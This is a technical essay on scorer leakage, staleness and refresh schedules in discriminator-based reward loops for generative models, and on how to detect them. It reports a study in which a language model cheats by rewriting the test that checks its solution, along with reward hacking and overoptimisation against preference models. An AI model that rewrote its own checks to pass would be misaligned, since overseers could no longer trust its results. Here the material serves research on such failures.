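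In economics, the same idea appears as "honest" estimation. Athey and Imbens (2015), in *Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Causal Effects*, use decision trees to find groups of people who respond differently to a treatment. They show the danger of using the same sample to choose groups and estimate their differences with a tree that splits the population in two only if the measured difference between the groups exceeds a threshold. If the true difference is zero, and the measurement's standard deviation and the threshold are both 1, the measured difference averages about 1.5 when the tree splits. In a second, independent sample, the difference between the same groups averages zero. Athey and Imbens therefore choose the groups with one sample and estimate the averages with another, which makes the estimates unbiased for the chosen groups.

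*Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests* (2015) extends the rule to forests by letting an honest tree use a person's outcome either to place its splits or to estimate effects, but not both. Honest trees would not replace sample splitting in a reward loop, because a generated row's label would still affect either the splits or the estimates of any tree trained on that row.

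*Honesty in Causal Forests* (Hou and Fernández-Loría, 2025) compared honest and ordinary forests on 7,500 benchmark datasets. An honest forest uses separate data to find groups and to estimate their effects. Where treatment effects varied strongly, it could need up to 27% more data to match an ordinary forest. Using all the data for both tasks made it easier to find the right groups, and this outweighed the bias. Hou and Fernández-Loría conclude that developers should choose honesty according to how well it performs, not by default. The same reasoning favours reusing the pool in a reward loop when leverage is tiny. It is a weaker argument against cross-fitting and out-of-bag scoring, which keep most of the data in use. The study also differs from a reward loop in that no generator trained on the forests' errors.

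They also note that honesty within each tree does not make the forest honest, because one tree's estimation sample overlaps with another tree's splitting sample. Cross-fitting has a similar limit, since a row's label affects the scores of rows in other folds, though never its own score. Only separate pools make all the scores independent of one another once the scorer is fixed.

*Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters* (Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2018) made cross-fitting widely known. The paper estimates a single quantity, such as the average effect of a treatment, using flexible models for everything else in the problem. Its proof combines cross-fitting with a formula in which small errors in those models nearly cancel. If the models improve fast enough with more data, the final estimate is approximately normal, and its error shrinks in proportion to one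 over the square root of the sample size.

Shi, Liu and Zhou (2026), in *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift*, use cross-fitting for a task similar to scoring generated rows. They train classifiers to distinguish two populations, convert the output into density ratios, and evaluate each fold with a classifier trained on the others. Their final estimates are averages, so errors from different folds can partly cancel, whereas a ranking keeps every row's error. Their formula also has a cut-off that needed a separate correction, because a small error can push an observation across it. The middle of the reward ranking is the same kind of cut-off, and cross-fitting alone doesn't correct mistakes there.

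Van Hasselt's *Double Q-learning* (2010) applies the separation to programs that learn by trial and error. Ordinary Q-learning estimates the value of each available action and takes the highest estimate as the value of the best action. This overstates the value on average, because the highest estimate is often high partly by luck. Van Hasselt keeps two sets of estimates, learned from different experiences, and uses one to choose the action and the other to value it. He proves that the result does not overstate the best action's value on average, though it can understate it. Scorer leakage biases scores in the opposite direction, lowering those of generated rows, but it also comes from using the same random outcomes twice.

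### Copies in both pools

A generator with little variety will put identical rows in both pools. If it samples uniformly from a million possible rows, about 0.5% of the update pool will also appear in a scorer pool of 5,000 rows. With 50,000 possible rows the share is about 10%, and with 5,000 it is about 63%.

If the generator produces a certain row far too often, the scorer pool will contain many copies of it, and a low score is correct. But a scorer may also treat one chance copy as conclusive. Suppose two equally common rows should both score 0.45, but only one has a copy in the scorer pool. In a forest with no depth limit, the 63% of trees that trained on the copy give that row 0, provided no real row is identical. Its score drops to about 0.17, while the other row still scores 0.45. The row's own label has not leaked into its score, but the ranking again depends on what the scorer has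 memorised.

Moving all copies of a row to the same side of the split would prevent this, but the scorer could then no longer detect that the generator repeats that row. For forests, a minimum leaf size is a better remedy, and it also helps with near-identical rows, which a search for exact matches would miss. If every leaf must contain at least 20 training rows, one copy can change a tree's score by only about 5 percentage points, but the scorer can no longer pick out groups of fewer than 20 rows.

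### Shared prompts and sources

Samples from the same prompt resemble each other even when no two are identical. Liu and colleagues have ten images per prompt. If a random split puts five images of a red bicycle in each pool, a scorer trained on one pool can learn to associate red bicycles with generated images and score the other five lower because of their subject.

The damage from leakage depends on how the update uses the scores. Liu and colleagues compare the best and worst images within each prompt, so a penalty that falls equally on all images of red bicycles cancels out, but it would still affect a single ranking of the whole pool. The paired answers in *Right in the Right Way* prevent part of the problem because the prompt carries no information about the label.

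The remedy is to split by prompt, so that all samples from one prompt go to the same pool or fold. The scorer then has to score images from prompts it has never trained on, which is harder. A pool of 5,000 images from 500 prompts, with 10 per prompt, also contains much less information than 5,000 independent images would. If images from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, a standard formula for clustered samples divides 5,000 by 1 + 9 × 0.5, leaving the equivalent of about 900 independent images. This loss comes from generating several images per prompt, but splitting by prompt makes it visible because the scorer can no longer rely on familiar prompts.

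### Real rows that train both models

All four designs split only the generated rows. Long and colleagues fine-tune their generator on the real training table and also use it to train every scorer. The generator may memorise some of those rows and reproduce them exactly, and the scorer may memorise that the same rows have the label 1.

The bootstrap arithmetic shows how this affects rewards in a forest with no depth limit. The example compares an ordinary generated row with one that exactly copies a real training row, and assumes that trees trained on none of these rows would score both generated rows at 0.4.

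| Generated row | Held-out score | Held-out reward | In-sample score | In-sample reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary row | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Exact copy of a real row | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.97 |

An indistinguishability reward is highest when a generated row scores 0.5. With a split, 63% of the trees have trained on the real original and score its copy at 1, which raises the copy's score to 0.78 and lowers its reward below that of the ordinary row. Without a split, the forest has trained on the same features with both labels, so the copy scores close to 0.5 and earns almost the maximum reward. Removing the split would therefore push the generator towards copying its training data. Long and colleagues ran the loop both with and without the split, and membership inference, an attack that tries to identify a generator's training records, was much more successful without it.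 The higher reward for copies may partly explain this result. The explanation is inferred from how the rewards are calculated, and testing it would require counting the copied rows with and without the split.

With the log-odds reward, the update favours copies even when the generated rows are split perfectly. The copy's held-out score of 0.78 gives it a reward of about +1.3, compared with −0.4 for the ordinary row.

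The remedy is to split the real data too, and train the scorers on real rows that the generator has never used. To evaluate image generators, Lopez-Paz and Oquab recommend withholding some real images, then training a new discriminator on them and on newly generated images. They warn that the discriminator used to train the generator may have overfitted to that generator's artefacts. Losing training data to the split matters most for small tables. Long and colleagues' Shoppers table, a record of visits to online shops, has 9,864 training rows. Reserving a fifth of them for the scorers would leave about 7,900 rows for the generator and fewer than 2,000 for the scorers.

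A random split of the real rows may not be enough either. Long and colleagues' Beijing table contains hourly air-quality measurements, and consecutive hours tend to be similar. Splitting the table by week would keep most near-identical hours on the same side of the split.

### Reusing real rows over many rounds

Each round brings new generated rows, so chance errors on the generated side tend to average out, but the real rows and their errors stay the same. Suppose one person in 10,000 has a certain occupation and the real table has 10,000 rows. The table contains nobody with that occupation 37% of the time, and three or more 8% of the time. If it contains none, every scorer in every round learns that the occupation never occurs in real data, and the update keeps making it rarer. If it contains three, the log-odds reward pushes the generator towards producing three times too many. More rounds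 and larger generated pools only make the generator match the chance errors in that one real sample more closely.

The dependence also builds up over rounds. After the first round, the generator has adapted to the real rows through the first scorer, and the next scorer compares the adapted generator with the same rows. Dwork and colleagues studied this kind of adaptive reuse in *The reusable holdout* (2015). An analyst who repeatedly checks ideas against the same held-out data, and lets each result guide the next idea, eventually overfits to that data without ever training on it. Their algorithm compares each result on the training data with the result on the held-out data. If the two differ by more than a noisy threshold, it returns the held-out result with added noise. Otherwise, it returns the training result. They prove that this keeps the answers accurate over a very large number of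 checks, as long as only a limited number of them reveal overfitting.

The algorithm estimates averages, so it can't simply replace the training of a scorer. The nearest equivalent would be training the scorer with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit the influence of any single row. This would make it harder for the scorer to memorise real rows, but would also make it somewhat less accurate, particularly for rare groups.

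Using different real rows in each round is simpler but leaves fewer rows for each scorer. Split over five rounds, Adult's 28,943 training rows would provide about 5,800 per scorer, and Shoppers would provide about 2,000. The portions would be independent, but the generator's initial fine-tuning would also need its own real rows.

The available evidence doesn't show that a short run needs such measures. Long and colleagues reused the same real rows in all five rounds. With separate generated pools, the AUC of their membership inference attack stayed within 0.02 of guessing on all five tables. That attack is designed to detect traces of individual records, and it could easily fail to flag a generator that consistently produces the wrong number of people in a rare occupation.

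## Refreshing the scorer as the generator changes

Sample splitting keeps a generated sample's own label out of its score, but it doesn't keep the scorer up to date. A scorer estimates the ratio of how common a sample is in the real data to how common it is in the output of the generator that supplied its training samples. Each generator update changes the correct ratio, so a scorer trained on samples from an earlier version is stale. Refreshing the scorer means retraining or updating it on samples from the current version.

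### What a stale scorer gets wrong

In the census example, the original generator produces too few retired people and too many students, so an ideal scorer gives retired people 0.75 and students 0.25. Suppose the first update corrects both shares. An ideal scorer trained on the new generator would give every row 0.5, because nothing is left to correct. The old scorer still gives 0.75 and 0.25, so a second update based on its ranking produces too many retired people and too few students.

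The error has a simple formula. Write p_old for the generator that supplied the scorer's training samples and p_new for the current one. For an ideal scorer, the stale log-odds are log(p_real(x) / p_old(x)) and the correct ones are log(p_real(x) / p_new(x)). The stale value is too high by

log(p_new(x) / p_old(x)).

A stale scorer therefore overrates samples that have become more common since it was trained. Its average error over the current generator's output equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the current and old generators. A language model assigns a probability to every row, so developers who keep a copy of the old generator can calculate each row's error and could subtract it from the stale scorer's log-odds.

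An error in the scores doesn't always change the ranking. Suppose the generator moves towards the real distribution at the same rate everywhere, so that log p_new equals (1 − s) × log p_old + s × log p_real, plus a constant, where s is the fraction of the distance covered. The correct log-odds are then (1 − s) times the stale ones, plus a constant. The order stays the same while s is below 1. When s reaches 1, all rows should score equally, and beyond 1 the stale order is reversed. In practice, updates correct some errors faster than others, so a stale scorer will start to rank some kinds of row wrongly while still ranking the rest correctly.

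Long and colleagues used the Adult table to compare a fixed scorer with one retrained every round. They found that retraining kept the reward useful, while the fixed scorer could become stale and worsen performance as the rounds went on. They show the comparison in a graph without quoting the numbers.

A fixed scorer may do the most harm on the Adult table. By the end of the standard runs, which refresh the scorer, a separate classifier could no longer tell real Adult rows from generated ones (an AUC of 0.50). On the other four tables, the AUC was still between 0.69 and 0.78. If a stale ranking goes wrong mostly when the generator is near the target, a fixed scorer might have remained useful on those tables for all five rounds. This prediction comes from the formula, which assumes an ideal scorer and even progress.

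A decline in later rounds can also have causes other than a stale scorer. Long and colleagues tried several update rules with the same refreshed scores, and one, adapted from a method called KTO, still became unstable in later rounds.

### Blind spots

The formula assumes that the scorer learned the old ratio correctly everywhere, but the scorer can learn the ratio only where it has training samples. Suppose neither the real table nor the first generator's output contains a 17-year-old with a doctorate. A random forest will still score such a row, using splits chosen for other rows. Some trees will group it with ordinary teenagers and others with ordinary doctorate holders. If the votes average about 0.5, the row gets nearly the maximum indistinguishability reward, and the next update trains the generator to make more rows like it. Testing the scorer on held-out rows from the first round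 won't reveal this problem, because those rows don't include any such people either.

Long and colleagues describe how the training loss can then keep falling while the generator learns to produce rows that the scorer rates as realistic but that don't bring the table any closer to the real one.

Refreshing corrects this once the new rows are common enough to appear in the scorer pool, where they are all labeled 0 and have no real counterparts. If they make up one row in 10,000, a scorer pool of 5,000 rows has a 61% chance of containing none. A refreshed scorer can therefore miss a new fault for a round or two while the fault spreads.

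An experiment in *Right in the Right Way* shows a similar pattern. A language model solves arithmetic puzzles and returns one file with its solution and another with the test that checks it, so it can cheat by rewriting the test. Its reward is the scorer's output D(x) if the test passes and zero otherwise, and the scorer keeps training alongside the model. Cheating rose around step 30 and then fell to nearly zero. The paper suggests that once cheating became common, the scorer learned to treat it as a sign of a generated answer.

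Arithmetic supports this explanation. About 10% of the example answers used as real data also cheat. If the generator cheats 10% of the time, an ideal scorer gives a cheating answer 0.5. If the generator's cheating rises to 50%, the ideal score for a cheating answer falls to 10/60, or 0.17, and the score for an honest answer rises to 90/140, or 0.64. A scorer fixed at the start would still give both kinds of answer 0.5.

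The finished model's cheating rate was 1%, compared with more than 96% for models trained from the same starting point on the test result alone. This comparison shows that having a scorer helped, but not whether refreshing it did, since a fixed scorer that happened to penalise altered test files might also have worked.

Scorers can also be too new for the samples they judge. In *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, Luo, Cao and Yu (2022) argue that when programs learn to act by imitating an expert, a discriminator gives roughly correct rewards only to programs similar to the one it last trained against. A neural network that keeps training on the latest behaviour tends to lose its ability to recognise earlier behaviour. The discriminator from the end of a successful run may therefore be unable to tell a beginner from the expert, and could give misleading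 rewards to a new program training from scratch.

Luo and colleagues propose combining discriminators from different stages of training. Their full method, which also changes the discriminator's inputs, earned higher returns than earlier methods on four simulated robot tasks with altered physics. The argument about forgetting applies to networks that train continuously. A random forest rebuilt from scratch each round retains nothing from earlier rounds, so it does not stop the generator from returning to an old mistake, but the next round's forest would penalise that mistake again.

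### Refreshing does not replace splitting

In the second round of the census example, a stale scorer gives students 0.25 when they should score 0.5. Suppose the developers retrain it on the same generated rows that it will rank. The training set has plenty of students, so their scores rise to about 0.5. But generated rows from an occupation with only two training rows now average 0.25 in-sample, as in the earlier leverage example, when they should also average 0.5. This second error arises because the scorer is ranking rows it was trained on, so correcting it requires separate samples, not just more recent ones.

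| | Ranks new samples | Ranks its own training samples |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer trained on the current generator | Fresh, no leakage | Fresh, with leakage |
| Scorer trained on an earlier generator | Stale, no leakage | Stale, with leakage |

A fixed scorer applied to new samples avoids leakage for the generated rows, but it becomes more stale with every generator update. Liu and colleagues' loop retrains the scorer each round without separating the pools, so its rewards are fresh but can leak. Developers could save time by generating one pool at the start, training a scorer on it and reusing its ranking in every round, but they would then get both leakage and staleness.

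Even a scorer retrained every round becomes slightly out of date as the generator changes during the round. Long and colleagues rank the update pool once and then train the generator on that ranking for about five minutes. Shorter rounds would keep the ranking more current but require more frequent sampling. With separate pools, every refresh also needs its own scorer pool, while a fixed scorer needs only one for the whole run.

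### Scoring a batch before training on it

Many systems have no long rounds. They generate a small batch, update both models and move on to the next batch. This makes it possible to get held-out scores without a second pool, by doing things in the right order:

1. The current generator produces a new batch.
2. The scorer scores the batch, and the program stores the rewards.
3. The generator trains on the batch with the stored rewards.
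4. The scorer trains on the batch, with the label 0, together with real samples.

At step 2, the scorer has not trained on any labels from the new batch, so every sample it scores is held out. Both models then train on the full batch. The scorer is one update behind the generator, but this matters little if each update is small.

The original algorithm for generative adversarial networks first trains the discriminator on samples from the current generator, then draws new samples for the generator's step. The discriminator is therefore up to date, but its scores are still held-out. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that frequent updates keep the discriminator close to optimal, as long as the generator changes slowly enough. An image generator that needs one pass through a network can produce the second batch quickly. Producing it takes much longer when each sample is a long text or a robot's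 attempt at a task.

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) applied the idea to programs that imitate an expert. Its algorithm records the program's behaviour, updates the discriminator on those recordings, and then scores the same recordings with the updated discriminator, so the scores are in-sample. Repeating real attempts at a task takes substantial resources, but the algorithm could have scored the recordings before updating the discriminator without needing any more attempts.

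How much this order matters depends on how much the discriminator trains between the two steps. In the earlier single-pass example, a linear scorer that trained on one sample at a time removed 5% of a generated sample's score. If the same scorer takes one step averaged over 1,000 samples, each label has a thousandth of the influence, and the step removes about 0.005%. A hundred steps on the same batch would remove about 0.5%. Ho and Ermon's algorithm updates the discriminator once per batch, so by this estimate its leakage is small. The estimate is only a guide for neural networks, and it doesn't apply to a random forest or any other scorer that trains to completion before it scores.

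Two recent systems avoid scorer leakage without needing separate pools, because they calculate rewards before updating the scorer. In *TAD*, the current discriminator scores the student robot's behaviour, and the program holds those rewards fixed while the student and the discriminator train in parallel. The new discriminator is used only on the next batch. The published algorithm of *Right in the Right Way* also calculates rewards before updating the scorer.

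### When replay brings leakage back

A replay buffer stores earlier samples so that a model can train on them again. The scorer can train on replayed samples and still score each new batch before training on it, because only the new batch's rewards matter, and that batch isn't in the buffer yet. *TAD* and *Right in the Right Way* both use replay this way.

Replay for the generator is riskier. Suppose a sample was scored at step 10 and the generator trains on it at step 50. The stored reward comes from a scorer that is 40 steps old, so developers may want to recalculate it with the latest scorer. But if that scorer has trained on the sample several times since step 10, the new reward is an in-sample score. Developers could avoid choosing between an outdated reward and a leaky one by keeping some stored samples out of the scorer's training altogether, though this would leave the scorer with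 fewer training samples.

The same problem can occur within a single batch. Some training methods pass over each batch several times. If the program recalculates rewards between passes while the scorer is training on the batch, only the first pass uses held-out scores. *TAD*'s best run makes four passes over each batch but keeps the rewards fixed, so the later passes don't introduce leakage.

Near-copies are harder to exclude than exact copies. If the generator changes slowly, a new batch can contain samples almost identical to ones in the scorer's buffer, which has the same effect as having copies in both pools. *TAD* may be more exposed to this than a text model because its scorer receives only eight numbers for the robot's joint positions, and many attempts at one task pass through similar positions. *Right in the Right Way* trains for one pass over its prompts, so a stored answer and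 a new one rarely share a prompt.

### What replay does to the target

Replay also changes what the scorer estimates. The generated samples it trains on now come from several versions of the generator, so an ideal scorer compares the real data with a mixture of those versions' outputs.

*TAD* keeps this mixture recent. Each step adds a batch of 2,560 sets of joint positions, from 256 attempts with 10 decisions each. The latest four batches hold 10,240 sets, close to the 12,800 in the fixed bank of teacher data. The discriminator that scores a new batch was last trained on the four batches before it.

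*Right in the Right Way* also trains the scorer on much older answers. Half of the generated answers in each scorer batch come from a buffer of recent ones, and half from a random sample of all the answers so far that passed the test. The paper includes the older answers to stop the scorer from forgetting earlier faults and to stop the generator from cycling between them.

A long memory can also push the generator past its target. Suppose 10% of the generator's current rows are students, which is the correct share, but the historical half of the mixture still contains 20%. The mixture is then 15% students, so an ideal scorer gives students 10/25, or 0.4, which still pushes the generator to produce fewer. With the historical share at 20%, the mixture would match the real table only if the current generator produced no students. As newer rows enter the history, its share of students falls and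 the push weakens. The generator could therefore overshoot and drift back, although small updates and a short memory would make the swings smaller. This arithmetic assumes an ideal scorer, and the size of the effect in a real run would depend on how quickly the buffer turns over.

### How often to refresh

Refreshing the scorer less often is sometimes better. If the scorer becomes much better than the generator, it can give every generated sample nearly the same low score, and the small remaining differences are a poor guide. A reward that changes at every step is also harder to optimise. Some systems therefore freeze the scorer until the generator catches up.

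*Right in the Right Way* trains only the scorer for the first 20 steps. After that, it updates the scorer only when its accuracy on the latest generated batch is below 80%. In the census example, even an ideal scorer is right only 60% of the time, so this rule would never block an update. But a scorer that had memorised its training rows could be 100% accurate on them. If the program measured accuracy after training on the batch, memorisation could block updates even as the generator changed. Measuring accuracy on the latest batch before training on it avoids this.

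*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025) uses a different rule. Its generator plays chords to accompany a live melody. Rewarding the generator only for harmony led it to repeat a few safe chords, so the paper adds a reward from a discriminator that compares its chord sequences with those in a dataset. For the first 200 steps, the discriminator updates once for every five generator updates. If each discriminator update uses only the latest batch, at most one batch in five could receive in-sample scores during this phase.

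After step 200, the discriminator updates only when its average reward over the last three generator updates exceeds 1.0. The reward is −log(1 − D(x)), which equals 1.0 at a score of about 0.63, so the discriminator stays frozen until it rates the generator's chords, on average, as more likely real than not. If the generator were perfect, an ideal discriminator would score every sequence 0.5, a reward of 0.69, and the updates would stop. Wu and colleagues let the discriminator become somewhat outdated because they want a reward stable enough to learn from.

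The table compares what trains the scorer in each system and when it changes.

| System | Generated samples that train the scorer | When the scorer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and Ermon | Latest recordings | Every step, before scoring them |
| Long and colleagues | A separate pool from the current generator | Every round, before scoring the update pool |
| Liu and colleagues | The round's own images | Every round, before scoring them |
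| *TAD* | Latest four batches | Every step, after scoring |
| *Right in the Right Way* | Half recent, half from the whole run | After scoring, if accuracy is below 80% |
| Wu and colleagues | Sequences from the current generator | Every fifth generator update at first, then when the reward exceeds 1.0 |
| Beltran-Velez and colleagues | New images from the original generator | Never, once the generator starts training |

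*TAD* reports trial runs that show how hard it is to judge an update schedule by the discriminator's accuracy. The student robot initially put an object on a plate in 26.2% of attempts. With 100 discriminator updates per step, the discriminator was soon about 99.8% accurate, but the student's success rate was 25.4%. With eight updates per step, a lower learning rate and softened labels, accuracy stayed between 70 and 80%, and the success rate was still about 26%. After the four-batch buffer was added, along with new inputs and a new reward formula, the success rate was 26.2%.

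The large improvement came when the student's learning rate was 25 times higher. Success reached 68.8% with the same discriminator recipe and 76.6% in the run with four passes per batch. These runs differ in several settings, so they don't prove that the learning rate was the cause, but they suggest that the earlier runs did poorly because the generator was learning too slowly rather than because the scorer was poorly timed. In another trial, success peaked at 42% during training with random rewards, so a brief rise in the training curve is weak evidence that a schedule works.

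### The case for a fixed scorer

Under the right conditions, a fixed scorer has the correct target built in. Beltran-Velez and colleagues freeze their scorer before the generator starts training. As the census arithmetic showed earlier, log-odds rewards and an equally weighted Kullback–Leibler penalty lead the generator to the real distribution. The objective itself shows why. Write p_base for the original generator and E_p for the average over samples from a new generator p. With an ideal scorer, the objective is

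E_p[log(p_real / p_base)] − E_p[log(p / p_base)]

= E_p[log(p_real / p)] = −KL(p ‖ p_real).

A Kullback–Leibler divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best possible generator reproduces the real data exactly. The scorer never needs refreshing because the penalty, log(p / p_base), equals the staleness error. As the generator changes, subtracting the penalty exactly cancels the amount by which the fixed scorer overrates each sample.

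The penalty must have the same weight as the reward. At half the weight, the best generator multiplies each original probability by the square of the density ratio. The census generator would then produce 59% retired people, 2% students and 39% everyone else. At double the weight, it would produce 18% retired people, 18% students and 63% everyone else, so it would stop about halfway to the real table.

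The penalty must also be measured from the generator that the scorer trained against. The next table shows the shares of retired people, students and everyone else when each round is trained to its optimum with equal weights. The original shares are 10%, 30% and 60%, and the real shares are 30%, 10% and 60%.

| Scorer | Penalty measured from | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Original generator | 30 / 10 / 60 | 30 / 10 / 60 |
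| Fixed | Latest generator | 30 / 10 / 60 | 59 / 2 / 39 |
| Refreshed | Latest generator | 30 / 10 / 60 | 30 / 10 / 60 |
| Refreshed | Original generator | 30 / 10 / 60 | 10 / 30 / 60 |

Refreshing the scorer while measuring the penalty from the original generator undoes the first round's progress. The generator is now correct, so the refreshed reward is zero for every row and only the penalty acts, pulling the generator back. With small steps instead of full optimisation, the generator would settle at the halfway point of 18, 18 and 63%. A weak penalty makes this pull small. *Right in the Right Way* uses a weight of 0.001 for writing stories and no penalty for its other two tasks. Long and colleagues' method has a fixed reference model but no pull towards it, because the reference probabilities don't depend on the generator being trained and only affect the size of each step.

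Beltran-Velez and colleagues showed that a fixed scorer can be very effective. For SiT, one of the four image generators they tested, it reduced the Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure of the difference between real and generated images, from 9.38 to 2.62. Because their scorer uses only pretrained features, the target is slightly different. It is the smallest change to the original generator that makes those features match the real data, so anything the features don't capture stays as it was.

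Some rewards never need refreshing because they contain no trained scorer. Long and colleagues also ranked generated rows by their distance to the closest real row. This ranking depends only on the real table, so it can't become stale, and no generated row's label can leak into it. In a separate set of runs on Adult, it reduced the distance between the real and generated tables from 0.059 to 0.038, the same as a refreshed classifier with separate pools. On the other four tables, both rewards changed that distance only slightly. However, this reward favours rows close to real ones regardless of how many the generator already produces, so a table made up of one real row repeated 10,000 times would get the maximum score.

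### What estimation error does to a fixed scorer

The argument for a fixed scorer assumes that its log-odds are correct. If they are wrong by e(x), the best generator is no longer p_real(x) but is proportional to

p_base(x) × exp(log(p_real(x) / p_base(x)) + e(x)) = p_real(x) × exp(e(x)).

Before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, an error of 0.1 makes a sample about 11% too common, and an error of 2 makes it more than seven times too common. Beltran-Velez and colleagues prove a related result, in which an imperfect scorer adds a term to the bound on the final generator's error. Training the generator longer can't remove the error caused by the scorer, because the wrong distribution is now the optimum.

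The scorer's largest errors are likely to be on kinds of rows missing from its training pool. Suppose 17-year-olds with doctorates never occur in the real data and make up one in 100,000 rows from the original generator. A scorer pool of 10,000 rows has a 90% chance of containing none. If the scorer gives such rows 0.999, the reward multiplies their probability by 999, and they grow to about 1% of the output. The penalty limits the damage but doesn't prevent it. Capping scores at 0.9, the highest score an ideal scorer would give with *TAD*'s softened labels, would reduce the multiplier to 9 and keep these rows below one in 10,000. But the cap would also stop the generator from fully correcting anything it underproduces by more than a factor of nine.

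Refreshing can repair such errors. Once the rows make up 1% of the output, a new pool of 10,000 contains about 100 of them, all labelled 0. A scorer trained on that pool can learn that they are false. If the penalty is measured from the latest generator, the target is again p_real(x) × exp(e(x)), where e(x) is now the new scorer's error. That error should be smaller wherever the generator has moved, because the new pool has more samples there.

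This repair relies on held-out scores. If the new scorer ranks its own training rows, its log-odds for unusual rows are too low, and the same formula makes those rows too rare even when they are faithful to the real data. A fixed scorer with a correctly weighted penalty is a reasonable choice for a short run where the generator stays close to its starting point. As the generator moves further away, its rewards depend more on regions where the original scorer had few samples, which strengthens the case for refreshing the scorer.

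## Detecting leakage in a training run

Developers can check for scorer leakage by ranking the same generated rows twice, once with the scorer in use and once with a new scorer trained on a fresh pool from the same version of the generator. The new scorer hasn't trained on any of the rows it ranks. If the two rankings differ by more than chance would explain, the rewards probably reflect memorised labels.

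### Comparing two rankings

Suppose an update pool has eight rows, and the scorer in use trained on all of them. Row B describes someone in a rare occupation and has a leverage of 0.5, while every other row has a leverage of 0.05. For simplicity, assume the fresh scorer has no noise.

| Row | Score from fresh scorer | Rank | Score from scorer in use | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.48 | 1 | 0.46 | 1 |
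| B (rare occupation) | 0.46 | 2 | 0.23 | 7 |
| C | 0.42 | 3 | 0.40 | 2 |
| D | 0.40 | 4 | 0.38 | 3 |
| E | 0.37 | 5 | 0.35 | 4 |
| F | 0.33 | 6 | 0.31 | 5 |
| G | 0.28 | 7 | 0.27 | 6 |
| H | 0.21 | 8 | 0.20 | 8 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. For n rows without ties it equals

1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n(n² − 1)).

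Row B moves five places and rows C to G move one place each, so the squared differences add up to 30 and the correlation is 1 − 180/504, or about 0.64.

Long and colleagues' update uses only which half of the ranking each row is in, so the share of rows that change halves matters more. Row B drops out of the top half and row E replaces it, so two of the eight rows, or 25%, change halves. Two unrelated rankings would put 50% of the rows in different halves on average.

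Developers should compare the rankings by reward, not by score, because leakage can affect the two differently under the indistinguishability reward. The fresh pool must come from the current generator, or the comparison will also measure staleness.

### Allowing for ordinary noise

Two scorers trained on different fresh pools also disagree, because each pool is a random sample. Suppose each scorer's noise is independent and has a quarter of the variance of the true signal. The correlation between the two scorers is then 1/1.25 = 0.8. If their scores are jointly normal with correlation r, the share of rows they put in different halves of the ranking is arccos(r)/π, which is about 20% here. A developer who compared only the scorer in use with one fresh scorer could easily mistake this disagreement for leakage.

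Training a third scorer on another fresh pool makes it possible to measure how much two fresh scorers disagree with each other. All three scorers need the same settings, pool size and real rows. If the fresh scorers put 20% of the rows in different halves, but the scorer in use disagrees with each of them on 28%, the extra 8 percentage points are the evidence of leakage.

That baseline is uncertain, so a careful audit would train more fresh scorers, say 19, making 20 with the one in use. If training on the update pool made no difference, each would be equally likely to agree least with the rest, and the scorer in use would do so by chance only 5% of the time. If a pool takes three minutes to generate, as assumed earlier for the Adult table, 19 pools take about an hour, which is practical once or twice in a run but not in every round.

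The direction of the differences also helps distinguish leakage from noise, which moves scores both up and down. Leakage lowers the scores of generated rows, usually most for rows with few similar ones. Developers can average each row's scores from the fresh scorers and subtract the score from the scorer in use. A gap that is wider for rare rows suggests uneven leverage. In a forest with no depth limit, the gap should be large for nearly every row.

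The check is useful even when a run is designed to keep its pools separate, because it can reveal a programming error, such as a random seed that produces the same rows twice. Long and colleagues tested the effect of the split by comparing finished generators, so their results don't show how many rows moved from one half to the other.

### Split preference models

The nearest precedent comes from training chat assistants on human feedback. A preference model learns from people's choices between pairs of responses, and its score for a new response serves as the reward. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) splits its comparisons into two halves, trains a separate preference model on each, then trains the assistant against one model and measures its progress with the other.

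The two models agreed closely for about the first 150,000 training samples. They then diverged, and the model that supplied the rewards gave the higher average score. Bai and colleagues repeated the experiment with models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and found that larger preference models were more robust. They cautioned that the results were not conclusive, because both preference models could fail in the same way. Having people compare versions of the assistant from different points in training was more rigorous, but slower and more expensive.

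This experiment tests how well a reward generalises, which is broader than leakage. The preference models learned from earlier responses and scored new ones that the assistant wrote during its training, so neither model had trained on the responses it scored. The gap can arise without leakage because optimisation favours responses that the rewarding model happens to overrate. If two scorers' scores have a correlation of 0.8, the top half of responses chosen by the first scorer averages 0.80 standard deviations above the mean on that scorer but 0.64 on the second.

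In *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) used the same check with stronger selection. They trained two preference models on separate sets of 10,000 comparisons, generated up to 256 responses to each prompt, and picked the response that the first model scored highest. They measured how far the second model's score fell below the first's. Stronger selection should widen this gap even between equally good models. If the two models' scores were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8, the gap would be about 0.2 standard deviations for the best of 4 responses and nearly 0.6 for the best of 256.

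A preference model that combined features such as readability and relevance using only 14 trained coefficients had a much smaller gap than a standard fine-tuned language model. Go and colleagues attribute this to the small number of coefficients, which leaves little room to fit the peculiarities of one sample.

A reward loop could use the same design. Developers would train an outside scorer on reserved real rows and fresh generated ones, refresh it as the generator changes, and never use it for rewards. If the loop's own rewards rise but the outside scorer's scores don't, the improvement isn't generalising. The cause could be leakage, a stale scorer or ordinary over-optimisation, so developers would still need the ranking comparison to identify leakage.

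### Why closeness to the real data can't settle it

A generated table can move closer to the real one even when there is leakage. A generator that copied random training rows would score extremely well on closeness, because the copies would have almost the same averages, proportions and correlations as the training table. When Long and colleagues removed the split, distances to the real data often fell even as membership inference became much more successful.

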